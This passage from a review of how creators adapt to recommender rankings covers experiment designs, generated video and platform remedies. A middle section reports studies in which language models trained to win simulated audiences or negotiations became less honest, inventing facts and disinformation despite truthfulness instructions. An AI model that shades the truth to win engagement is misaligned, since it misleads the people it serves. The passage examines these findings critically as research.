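4. They use the known random assignment to correct for most of the bias that errors in the first two models would cause.

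When all 100 videos in the example are treated, the new ranking doubles every term in the fraction, so the doubling cancels out and the estimated effect is correctly 0. On Weixin Channels, the corrected estimates agreed with those from the separate markets on all three outcomes, including the loss.

This solves the problem of competition for places but not that of exogenous feedback. The calculation takes the supply of videos as given, and Zhan and colleagues explicitly leave long-run effects on supply to future work. Even their separate markets ran for only eight days, which gave creators little time to notice a new algorithm and film something different.

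### Separate markets as a test of creators' responses

Separate markets can reveal how creators respond if they run for longer, because a creator's whole audience gets the new ranking and her new videos stay in her own market. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this design on one of the largest short-video platforms. The experiment matched the share of users to the share of videos, so that 5% of users, for example, would choose from 5% of the videos. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, they would barely affect any one creator.

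In the treatment market, the platform reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Su and colleagues counted the videos that attracted an audience after this help ended. Within seven days, the treatment market had 119% more videos with over 100 positive reactions, and 59% more with over 1,000. The researchers found that the gap kept widening because creators in the treatment market were making more videos that could find an audience.

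This is unusually direct evidence that a ranking can change what creators supply, since an election or a new fashion would have affected both markets. But Su and colleagues do not describe how the videos changed. Creators may have posted more often or made videos that people liked better. The experiment gave neglected videos extra exposure, so it also does not show what creators do when a platform gives more weight to clicks or comments.

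Zhan and colleagues point out that platforms run hundreds of experiments at once, and that giving each its own market would leave every market too small to yield clear results. In *Online Matching* (2023), engineers divided a catalogue of new videos into ten slices and used one slice per experiment, which leaves room for ten separate tests. Separate markets also deny viewers access to videos they might have preferred, and engineers have to maintain several versions of the platform.

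The two markets may not be completely separate, either. A creator in the control market could hear from a friend that shocking openings are working and start using them, even though the ranking in her own market doesn't reward them. That would make the two markets more alike and hide part of the effect.

### Clusters and switching

A less demanding design changes the ranking only for the people around a particular creator. LinkedIn calls its version "ego clusters", and *Feedback Shaping* used it to measure the effects of the creator-friendly feed. The team picked a sample of members, the "egos", and randomly assigned each to treatment or control. It then changed the feeds of the ego's connections, not the ego's own feed, and measured what the ego did. If the cook had 300 connections on LinkedIn, all 300 would see her posts under the new ranking, so she would experience roughly what she would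 after a full launch.

This design can detect only large effects, because each cluster counts as a single observation however many people it contains. Clusters also overlap. Someone connected to both a treated and an untreated ego can have only one ranking, which dilutes the treatment, and the LinkedIn team expects this to make its estimates too low. Finally, the design depends on creators having a known audience. On an app that mostly recommends videos by strangers, experimenters can't know in advance whose feeds to change.

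Platforms can also switch a whole region to the new ranking. Most videos in Polish have Polish viewers, so a platform could change the ranking in Poland but not in Hungary. Creators in Poland would then have the full incentive to adapt, and few of their new videos would reach the comparison group. But there are few countries to assign, and an election in one of them could easily change its videos more than the ranking did.

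In a switchback test, the platform alternates between the old and new rankings over time in the same market. This suits outcomes that change immediately, such as clicks. If the platform switched every week and creators took two months to change their style, they would be responding to a mixture of the two rankings, and the catalogue would be much the same in both kinds of week. Switching every six months would give creators time to respond, but holidays, news and fashion would also differ between the periods. Zhan and colleagues rejected cluster and switchback tests for Weixin Channels because its markets were too interconnected and its outcomes varied too much over time.

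### Natural experiments and simulation

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, creators have the full incentive to respond, and researchers can study the change as a natural experiment, as Shen did with headlines after Facebook's announcement of July 2022. But the date of such a change isn't chosen at random. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, warn that a non-random roll-out, or another algorithm change at the same time, can distort the result. An announcement complicates the result further, because creators may respond to what they think the company said as well as to the ranking itself.

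All these methods except simulation require the platform to change its ranking for at least some real people. Hron and colleagues propose using simulations like theirs as an audit before launch, to find out what content a planned ranking would encourage. Such an audit can reveal a problem before any real creator has changed style, but it relies on the same assumptions about creators as their model. It also predicts only the end state, so a company can't use it to find out whether the change will take a month or three years.

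A platform could combine these methods, for example by using separate markets to measure how fast a few thousand creators respond and then putting that speed into a simulation of the full launch. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining experiments, observation and theory in this way, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

### What the chronological-feed experiments measured

The same limitation affects some of the best-known academic research on social media. Around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. The experiment measured how the switch affected those users while politicians, newsrooms and everyone else kept posting for an audience that mostly still had the ranked feed.

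Facebook's chronological feed still contained posts written to suit the ranking, as did the one in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. If Facebook abandoned ranking altogether and parties stopped writing attacks, the effect on users might be quite different.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to claims that the Meta experiments "rule out" moderate or large effects on polarisation and extremism. They think experiments on individuals probably underestimate such effects, because people influence one another. In one of their examples, an experiment let American Facebook users tell their friends they had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users and another 280,000 through their friends, so a study of the users alone would have missed more than four fifths of the effect.

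They also argue that removing a cause may not undo its effects. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would speak the language about as well as before, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a few months with a chronological feed may not reverse attitudes that formed over ten years.

These are good reasons not to assume that a small effect on individuals means a small effect on society, but they are not evidence that the effect on society is large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that feedback can also dampen or even reverse an effect.

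Experiments of this kind also have clear strengths. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, call experiments on real platforms the "gold standard" for measuring the effects of an intervention, because participants encounter it where they normally would. Randomisation also removes the problem that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't. An experiment like that of Guess and colleagues is therefore a good way to find out what will happen to someone who turns off the ranked feed in her settings, but not what would happen if ranking were turned off for everyone.

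A larger sample does not solve the problem. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform that gave randomly chosen users random videos instead of personalised ones. With so many participants, it can estimate users' reactions very precisely. But the platform has about 200 million users, so at least 96% of them kept the usual algorithm, and creators had little reason to change what they made.

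*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation based on real data to estimate what would happen if the switch to a chronological feed were more widespread. It assumes users follow the opinion leaders whose posts they shared in the previous month, and shows them those leaders' content in chronological order. The switch made the debate less segregated in every run, and the effect grew as the switch covered more of the system. The paper contrasts this with the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X, where turning off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party.

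The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. People can take part in a less divided discussion network and still dislike their opponents as much as before. The simulation shows how a measure of the whole system can change when a measure of individuals does not. But it offers no evidence about whether opinion leaders would write different posts, which would be the exogenous feedback.

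### What outside researchers can do

According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), platforms rarely let outsiders run experiments, are highly selective when they do, and usually don't disclose their own tests. A company may therefore already have measured how its creators respond to a ranking without anyone outside knowing.

One way around this is to have participants install a browser extension that reorders their feed before it appears on screen. Piccardi and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,256 users of X in the ten days before the 2024 American election. A language model scored political posts for hostility to democratic norms, and the extension moved the hostile ones up or down. Participants who saw fewer of them became less hostile to the other party and were temporarily less angry and sad, while those who saw more changed in the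 opposite direction.

The extension could rearrange only the posts that X had already selected. More importantly for exogenous feedback, no politician would notice that a thousand people were seeing his posts lower in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't measure equilibrium effects. Measuring those would require changing the feeds of whole groups together.

Researchers can change a whole group's feeds if they build the platform themselves. *Yourfeed* (2022) presents a research platform that could assign participants to separate "worlds", each with its own algorithm and history. Researchers could compare the diversity of content between worlds, and the differences would include any effect of the algorithm on what people post. But study participants have no career or election depending on their posts, so they may not bother to adapt.

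Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that outside researchers can run their own recommenders, apps and moderation services on open platforms such as Bluesky, for real users and without the company's permission. These experiments are more realistic than those on an artificial platform, but the groups are harder to isolate because replies and reposts carry the effects of one treatment into the other group.

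Researchers could recruit 40 hobby communities on Bluesky, each with its own feed, and rank posts by number of replies in half the feeds and by date in the other half. After six months, they could check whether members whose feeds were ranked by replies had begun to write more provocative posts. Members would have to consent, and those who knew the purpose of the study might behave differently. Many would also have readers who never use the community's feed, which would weaken their incentive to adapt to its ranking. Because the researchers would be assigning communities rather than individuals, they would have only 40 independent observations, even if members wrote 100,000 posts.

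## What changes when content can be generated at almost no cost?

Human creators may need months to change what they make, partly because every new video takes work. Generative models, which produce text, pictures or video on request, make that change cheaper and faster. The cook could post twenty videos in the time one used to take, or generate ten openings for the same risotto video and keep whichever holds viewers longest. A company with enough data could also train the generator itself on audience responses, so that it produces shocking openings without anyone asking for them.

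All three changes have begun. Cheap production is visible in the number of videos people now generate. The evidence for rapid testing, and for generators trained on audience response, comes mainly from advertising, where platforms have the click data and a financial reason to use it.

### How much generated video is there?

*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) gives one team's account of how much faster it can now make videos. Zou's team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video with animated graphics. Now a language model writes a program that draws the frames. The team makes three to five videos a day if Zou checks each one, which is 15 to 25 times the old rate. Without professional quality checks, it could make about twenty a day, or 100 times the old rate.

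*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates how many videos people generate in a year by combining two direct measurements with companies' own figures.

| Service | Videos per year | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 22 million | Public feed, recorded for 54 days |
| HeyGen | 111 million | Counter on the company's homepage, watched for 90 days |
| Kling, Veo in Flow, MiniMax, Vidu and Higgsfield | 2.3 billion | Companies' figures |
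| Grok Imagine | 3.8 billion | Company's figures, converted to single videos |

The total is about 6.2 billion, more than half of it from one service. It leaves out services that publish no figures, but it includes videos that nobody except their creator ever saw. If someone generates thirty versions and posts only the best one, the total includes all thirty.

Generated videos can make up a much larger share of uploads than of what people watch. If half of all uploads were generated but each got a tenth as many views as an ordinary video, they would account for only about 9% of views. Their share of views is also harder to measure, because someone has to identify the generated videos and count their views.

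Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, studied generated content in search results on TikTok and Instagram. They searched a few hashtags over a few days in three EU countries and warn that their statistics hold only for those searches. Search results also differ from a recommended feed because the user has asked for something. Zou and Xu report that platforms have published no numbers for videos made by Zou's method.

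### Generators trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ads. An advertiser types in some text, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser picks up to five for Facebook to show. The tool's first model imitated a set of chosen examples. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later model, AdLlama, which learned from clicks in three steps:

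1. The team collected past ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click rate as the winner.
2. They trained a scoring model to give winners higher scores than losers.
3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the text generator until it wrote high-scoring ads, with penalties for long texts and for drifting too far from the original model.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or an imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created an average of 19.9 versions of ad text, compared with 16.8 for the others, but no more ads, so they were trying more versions of each ad.

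This is good evidence that training on audience response works outside the laboratory. But Jiang and colleagues compared AdLlama with another language model rather than with human writers, and they measured clicks and views but not whether the ads were accurate. They use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, so a model trained this way could learn to attract people who don't buy anything.

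The loop was also incomplete, because the team trained AdLlama once, on past ads. To close it, Meta would have to train the next model on the clicks that AdLlama's own ads received, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a next step. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar generator, meant to get more clicks in online tests than human-written text for the same product.

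Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has combined its recommender with a video generator. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which represents each video by two sets of codes, one for subject and one for style. The recommender predicts the codes of a video that a particular user would like. A language model turns these into instructions for each shot, and other software produces the pictures, sound and effects. Training rewards the system mainly for users' reactions, with limits on how far a video may stray from the user's predicted interests or fall in quality. Kuaishou used the system for advertisements on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, and in tests it raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87% compared with the existing recommender.

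Making a video is now one of the system's own actions, so generated videos fall inside the specification. If Kuaishou's generator started producing more shocking openings because they attracted clicks, that would be behavioural feedback. An ordinary A/B test could detect it, provided the control group never saw the generated videos. Human creators who lost viewers to these videos would still be outside the specification, so their response would still be exogenous.

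### Training language models to win an audience

Neither company reports whether its generator became less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with simulated audiences. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 separate test items.

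For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", it learned to reproduce the version that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

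Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the texts were misleading or harmful. The table shows the results of text feedback. The first row for each task gives the share of contests won against the untrained model, where 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 55.9% |
| | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
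| Elections | Contests won | 50% → 53.0% | 50% → 54.9% |
| | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won | 50% → 57.5% | 50% → 52.4% |
| | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. In another, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

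The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's fell by 29% on the same task. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen, and the two models were trained by different methods.

Some of the changes involve very few texts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. El and Zou repeated the judging three times, but that does not show how much the result would vary with other products or a second round of training. Any increase in Qwen's deception also came with almost no gain in sales.

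The harms also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead of life stories. The trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

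Real people took part in only one check, which compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the rate among simulated readers. This supports using the simulation to predict which pitches people prefer, but it doesn't show how people would respond to false news over time. Simulated readers cannot look up the number of deaths or unfollow an account that got it wrong, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

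The experiment also contains no recommender, because each reader chose between two texts. It shows what a creator's generator might learn if she trained it on engagement, which would make her response to a ranking faster and less deliberate. The cook's software could start exaggerating without her deciding that it should, and she might not notice.

### Would people keep making content?

In the clickbait model, the outcome depends on the cost of gaming relative to quality, and a generator may reduce both. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, leave clickbait out and ask whether people would continue to create at all. In their model, creators share an audience in proportion to how much each produces, adjusted for quality. The generator learns from people, so its output depends on theirs:

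generator's output = a·sᵇ,

where s is the total human output, a measures how efficiently the generator uses it, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly its output grows with s.

Suppose two people compete for 100 views, each unit of output costs as much as one view is worth, and a and b are both 1, so the generator always matches the total human output. Without the generator, each person produces 25 units, gets 50 views and makes a profit worth 25 views. With it, the generator gets half the views, and each person's output and profit fall by half, to 12.5.

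Yao and colleagues prove that such a competition has exactly one equilibrium if, as human output grows, the generator's output grows at least as fast as the audience. They describe the result as closer to symbiosis than conflict, because in a large market the generator reduces total human output by no more than a constant factor. But that factor rises with a, so a very efficient generator could leave little human work. In their simulations, human output and profits fall as the generator improves.

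In an extension of the model, every creator chooses between making her own work and using a free generator. Under certain conditions on growth, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to the generator. As the number of creators grows relative to the audience, all but the most efficient few switch, and those few may do better than before because they face less competition from other people.

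When creators work on several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In one example, creator A switches to the generator, and B responds by producing less. The generator then has less to learn from, so A goes back to her own work. B now switches, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

This cycle happens only if the generator gets worse as soon as people produce less. A real generator keeps what it has already learned, so A might have no reason to go back. The model also assumes that creators work either entirely by hand or only with the generator, which excludes a cook who tests her own recipe and generates the graphics. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) uses a different model and concludes that human creation on every topic eventually stops and that a creator can only delay this. Neither result is a forecast, because nobody has measured how fast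 real generators lose or gain quality as human output changes.

### Can platforms still find good new videos?

Zou and Xu argue that cheap production will break the usual way of choosing among new videos. They say a platform first shows a video to perhaps 100 people, then to 500 if it does better than similar videos, and so on. These trials use up viewers' attention, which does not grow with the number of videos. If uploads increase tenfold, the platform can either give each video a tenth as many trial viewers, which makes the results more random, or use ten times as much viewing time for trials. If trials already take 10% of viewing time, the second option would leave no time for anything else.

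They also expect good videos to make up a smaller share of uploads, because cheap tools increase the number of videos but not the number of people with something to say. Suppose a trial promotes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, about a third of the promoted videos will be good. If only 0.05% of uploads are good, fewer than one in 200 promoted videos will be good.

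In Zou and Xu's simulation of three rounds of trials, the final selection consists almost entirely of good videos until uploads triple. The share of good videos then falls to 12% at ten times the original number of uploads and 0.1% at a hundred times. Even if good videos multiply as fast as the rest, their share is about 10% at a hundred times. Zou and Xu chose the parameters for illustration and have no platform data. Changing one parameter at a time moves the point at which good videos become a minority to between 3 and 40 times the original number of uploads.

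The arithmetic is correct, but the single-trial example exaggerates the problem. If a video had to pass three independent trials of the same accuracy, about 27% of the videos that passed would be good, even if only 0.05% of uploads were. Each trial would still need enough viewers.

A platform can learn about a video from its content before showing it to anyone, which weakens the assumption that it learns only by showing the video to people. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) reports a live test in which a recommender that analyses the videos themselves increased the number of videos users watched for at least a quarter of their length by 41% (margin of error 21% to 61%). *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes earlier work on 5.3 million YouTube videos, in which a model used only a video's content and channel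 to predict accurately how much of it people would watch. A platform could also treat a thousand near-identical videos as one and test a few of them.

The hundredfold increase is also doubtful, because it is based on what Zou's team could produce without careful checks, not on a count of uploads. With checks, the team still makes at least 15 times as many videos as before, which suggests that carefully made videos may multiply too.

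Zou and Xu are more convincing about videos designed to do well in trials. In their simulation, when uploads triple and all the additional videos just meet the platform's standard for promotion, good videos make up only 7% of the final selection. More trial viewers would not help, because the trials already give precise measurements of the wrong thing. Software that predicts engagement has the same weakness, and creators can use similar software to choose among generated versions before uploading.

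New creators would probably suffer first. A platform without enough viewers to test new content on can rely on a channel's record, which new creators don't have. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect established accounts that attract advertisers and to make entry harder for everyone else.

Some publishers have already limited submissions. Zou and Xu recount that a science fiction magazine closed submissions in February 2023 after receiving more than 500 generated stories in twenty days, and that Amazon later limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. The magazine closed submissions because its editors ran out of time to read them, so its case is not evidence that trials on users had failed. Medium, a writing platform, changed its ranking in 2023 to promote stories that human editors had nominated and its staff had approved.

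A flood of content also lowers the average payment per item from any fixed pool. TikTok's American creator fund divided a fixed $200 million by share of views, and one well-known creator said his rate had halved to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined. TikTok closed the fund in December 2023. Yao and colleagues mention a similar complaint from Universal Music Group, which withdrew its songs from TikTok and accused it of letting generated recordings dilute musicians' royalties. Universal made this claim during a commercial dispute, and it doesn't show how much generated music people heard.

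### Writing for assistants and AI search

An assistant that answers questions by reading web pages and citing a few of them is also a kind of ranker, because it selects which sites the user hears about. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that dialogue agents were "particularly prone" to exogenous feedback, and pointed to their emerging effects on web search, content recommendation and writing. They described the agent's state as the conversation so far and its actions as the words it produces, which leaves out the people who write web pages.

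Suppose the cook runs a recipe site and wants an AI assistant to cite it. She might put exact quantities and a short answer at the top of the page, which would also help human readers. Or she might add that twelve chefs tested the recipe, if she noticed that the assistant cited pages with such claims more often.

She could also test her changes much faster than on a video app, where she has to publish a video and wait for people to watch it. With an assistant, she could give two versions of her page to a similar language model a thousand times overnight and publish only the one that did better.

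El and Zou point out that if customers let an assistant choose products for them, a seller who trains on simulated customers is training on something close to the real audience. In that case, their experiment is more direct evidence that optimised text can sway a language model, since the trained writers beat the untrained ones in all six comparisons in the table. But the gains were small, and choosing between two sales pitches differs from selecting sources among many web pages, so the results do not show how many citations the cook would gain by rewriting her page.

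*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies language models that bargain with each other. Training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made it a stronger bargainer but less honest. The wording stayed bland while the offers moved past the point where the other side should have walked away, so a filter for sensational language would have missed the problem.

A researcher could test whether assistants are changing what people write by comparing pages on sites that get many visitors from assistants with pages on similar sites that get few, before and after an assistant changes how it picks its sources.

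Which creators keep producing could matter as much as how they rewrite their work. If people get the cook's recipe from the assistant and never visit her site, she earns nothing from advertising there and may stop testing recipes, even if the assistant always cites her.

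## What can platforms and regulators do about it?

A platform can try to stop rewarding the cook's shocking openings, or it can account for creators' likely reactions when deciding how to rank videos and pay creators. Regulators can require platforms to study those reactions and publish the findings. Most of these remedies change what creators gain from a particular kind of video, so they can cause exogenous feedback too.

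### Adding a better signal to the score

The easiest change is to add another term to the ranking score. In the first example of a weighted score, a provocative video scored 0.26 and a calm one 0.15. Suppose the platform also asks a small sample of viewers whether they want more videos like the one they just saw, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. If the model predicts that 30% would say yes to the calm video and 10% to the provocative one, giving this prediction any weight above 0.55 ranks the calm video first.

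Few people answer surveys, so the ranking would rely mostly on the model's predictions, which creators can influence. If satisfied viewers tend to watch videos with soft music, the cook can add soft music. Surveys have also had mixed results, as with Facebook's prompts and the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues re-ranked by what readers said they wanted.

A platform can also subtract points for clickbait, but the effect depends on how easily creators can avoid the penalty. An editor can replace a penalised phrase such as "you won't believe" in seconds. A penalty for videos that people leave soon after clicking is harder to avoid, because the creator has to make the video match its title. But it also hits a cook's ten-second clip on oven temperatures, which viewers leave because they have their answer. After Facebook began to penalise "engagement bait" in 2017, some news sites may have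 found a replacement for it within a month.

Platforms can use human judgement to decide what to promote, since it is harder to fool. Medium promotes stories that editors have nominated, and a feed could similarly favour publishers with a good record for accuracy. But the platform then has to decide whose judgement counts, and new creators have no record yet.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

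Platforms can rank posts higher when people from opposed groups both like them, an approach often called bridging. X uses this approach to choose which Community Notes (user-written corrections) appear under posts. One simple version multiplies the approval rates of two groups instead of averaging them. The figures below are invented.

| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Product |
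|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B's party | 60% | 2% | 31% | 0.012 |
| Proposal with some support on both sides | 25% | 20% | 22.5% | 0.050 |
| Risotto recipe | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.160 |

The attack scores higher than the proposal on average approval, but the proposal scores much higher on the product of the approval scores. Ranking by the product therefore gives a party that wants reach a reason to look for common ground.

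It also has a reason to post recipes, which do best of all. A well-researched article about corruption in group B's party might get much the same reactions as the attack, and an editor could decide such articles are no longer worth posting. Activists could also set up accounts that behave like group B's members and approve of group A's posts. A platform could reduce the incentive to post recipes by comparing political posts only with each other, but the corruption article would still do badly.

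### Does every new metric fail in the end?

Creators will respond to any metric that affects their reach, but the response can be good or bad. Political parties said that Facebook's 2018 change led them to write more attacks, whereas German newspapers had responded to its earlier changes by publishing more political news.

A useful test of a new metric is to ask what the easiest way to raise it would be. A party can get more comments by insulting someone, which takes a minute and makes the feed worse. An editor who wants readers to say a week later that an article was useful may have to publish a useful article. But the delay makes these answers slow and expensive to collect, and readers may have forgotten the article by then. Even a good metric may get worse once creators have had time to find an easier way to raise it, so a platform would need to keep checking what they are doing.

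### LinkedIn's creator term

Instead of looking for a metric that creators cannot exploit, a platform can count their needs as part of what it optimises. LinkedIn's creator-friendly feed does this for one need, which is to get some response from other people. *Feedback Shaping* explains how the team built it:

1. They sampled a month of data on 100 million active users and trained a model to predict whether each would post something in the following week. The inputs included how many reactions the user had recently received.
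2. For each user, they compared the predicted chance of posting with the chance if the user had received more reactions. The difference per reaction is the user's "feedback sensitivity".
3. They fitted a smooth curve to these differences, because each extra reaction matters less to someone who already gets many.
4. They added the sensitivity to the feed's score.

The score of a post for a particular reader is then

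α × value to the reader + (1 − α) × p × C,

where p is the probability that the reader will react, C is the creator's sensitivity, and α (which again has a new meaning) sets the balance between the two. Suppose α is 0.5 and p is 0.1 for both of two posts. The first is worth 0.300 to the reader, and one more reaction would raise its author's chance of posting again by 1 percentage point. The second is worth 0.295, but its author's chance would rise by 10 points. The scores are 0.1505 and 0.1525, so the second post goes first at very little cost to the reader.

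The estimates suggested that people who visited LinkedIn about once a month were more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors, so the new term tends to move attention towards occasional users.

The team tested two versions, one using a simple rule in which sensitivity falls as expected feedback rises and the other using the model described above. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

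| Measure | Simple rule, compared with no creator term | Model, compared with simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators retained from week to week | +5.26% (p = 0.02) | +3.5% (p = 0.19) |
| Likes, comments and shares on mobile | +4.99% (p = 0.01) | No significant change |
| Likes, comments and shares on desktop | No significant change | +9.72% (p = 0.03) |
| People commenting each week | No significant change | +2.98% (p = 0.04) |
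| Total reshares | No significant change | +12.04% (p = 0.04) |

The model's further gain in retention could easily be chance, so the evidence that the term keeps creators posting comes from the simple rule. The model's other gains are only just significant, and when a team checks many measures, a few will look significant by luck. The tests on readers found small improvements or no change, so the feed does not seem to have got worse for them.

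The model may also be wrong about why people post. Someone with a new job may get many congratulations and post again because she has more to say, and the model would then overestimate the effect of the congratulations. The team acknowledges the risk of such hidden causes but does not correct for them. The live tests avoid this problem because they compared randomly chosen groups.

With the new term, LinkedIn's system considers whether a creator will post again, but not what they will post. The score is the same whether the reactions are thanks or insults, so a creator who posts again whenever their posts start arguments counts as highly sensitive to feedback and gets more exposure. The team suggests studying different kinds of feedback separately, which might help.

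### When counting creators helps in a simulation

A broader version would let the recommender learn how creators' circumstances develop over time. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, built one for a simulated platform with 50 users and 10 creators, each starting with 20 items. Creators who did well made more items and moved towards the topics that had brought them approval. Those whose satisfaction fell below a threshold left, and nobody replaced them. The system maximised

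(1 − λ) × user's benefit + λ × creator's gain from the recommendation,

where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. The creator's gain is the difference between her predicted future satisfaction if the system recommends her item now and if it doesn't.

With λ up to about 0.6, creators did better and users lost little. At some settings users gained too, presumably because more creators stayed. When λ was close to 1, users did noticeably worse, but still better than with random recommendations.

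These results depend on an assumption about creators' satisfaction. In the main simulation, it rises with the logarithm of the attention a creator has received, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.69, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.01. The system therefore favours small creators, who gain most from extra attention. When Zhan and colleagues made satisfaction rise linearly with attention, the system could no longer identify which creators needed help, and taking their satisfaction into account made little difference.

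In another test, one group of creators gained satisfaction faster than the other. The system favoured that group, and total satisfaction rose, but fewer creators remained on the platform. A company that reported only total satisfaction would have called this a success. If it wants to keep many creators, it has to measure how many remain.

### Finding the videos that make people post

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company that combined its recommender with a video generator, has also tried to turn more viewers into creators. *ALM-MTA* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates which of the videos a person watched led them to upload one of their own.

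For each video a person has watched, the software predicts the chance that she will upload something, first using her full viewing history and then with that video removed. If the chance is 3% with a dance video in her history and 2.4% without it, the dance video gets credit for 0.6 percentage points. The recommender can then show more of the videos that raise the chance of an upload.

A creator who uploads a dance after watching one may have been planning to film it anyway, and watched the video for the same reason, which makes it hard to tell whether the video influenced her. Liu and colleagues use front-door adjustment, which relies on an intermediate step between watching and uploading. The step is inspiration, which nobody can observe, so their software estimates it partly from how closely the upload resembles the videos she had seen. They use a second model to check that this estimate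 doesn't simply reveal whether she uploaded something. The method gives the right answer only if watching affects uploading entirely through inspiration and hidden plans don't affect inspiration. The second condition is doubtful, because someone who already meant to film a dance would probably both watch dances and upload something similar.

The system raised the number of daily users by 0.04% and the number of daily creators by 0.6%. These gains suggest that the system is useful, but they are weaker evidence that it correctly explains each upload.

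Neither figure shows what the new videos are like. The easiest videos to imitate may inspire the most uploads. If so, the system would promote dances and challenges over long documentaries and fill the catalogue with copies. Kuaishou could check this by comparing how similar new uploads are with and without the system.

### The danger of optimising more

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues are wary of recommenders like the one in this simulation. A system that optimises for creators as well as viewers accounts for more of the domain, but they argue that it requires information to flow between roles that people had kept apart. They call this risk "inappropriate flow", and warn that ever better optimisation may damage unwritten norms.

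With its creator term, for example, LinkedIn infers from a user's past behaviour how much she needs other people's approval, and uses this to decide what her colleagues see. She may be glad of the extra comments, but she didn't reveal that need so that LinkedIn could use it to make her post more. The white paper also raises the question of whether it is acceptable at all to design incentives that turn people into both creators and consumers of content, as Kuaishou's system is meant to do.

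The warning is not evidence that creator-aware ranking has harmed anyone. A platform that leaves creators out of its objective can still influence them, as when the cook changed her videos to suit the app. But a platform that models her responses can influence her deliberately, and if it aims for more uploads, it may learn to keep her posting when she would be happier to stop.

A more cautious platform could measure its effects on creators without giving its software a new target to optimise. It might track how many calm creators leave each month and have people investigate if the number rises. This approach depends on somebody acting on the figures.

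### Why paying for popularity can waste effort

A platform can change how it rewards creators, with money or exposure, while still showing each user the best match. Most reward schemes follow two principles that sound fair: better content earns at least as much as worse content, and the total reward to creators never falls when one creator's content improves. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* that any scheme with both properties can lose a substantial share of the value creators could provide to users.

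Suppose 70 users want baking videos and 30 want comedy. Two creators can each make one video on either subject equally well and at no cost, and a video is worth 1 to each user who wants it. The table compares paying creators per view with paying each creator for what she adds, which is the benefit users would lose if her video disappeared.

| Videos | Pay per view | Pay for what each adds | Total benefit to users |
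|---|---|---|---|
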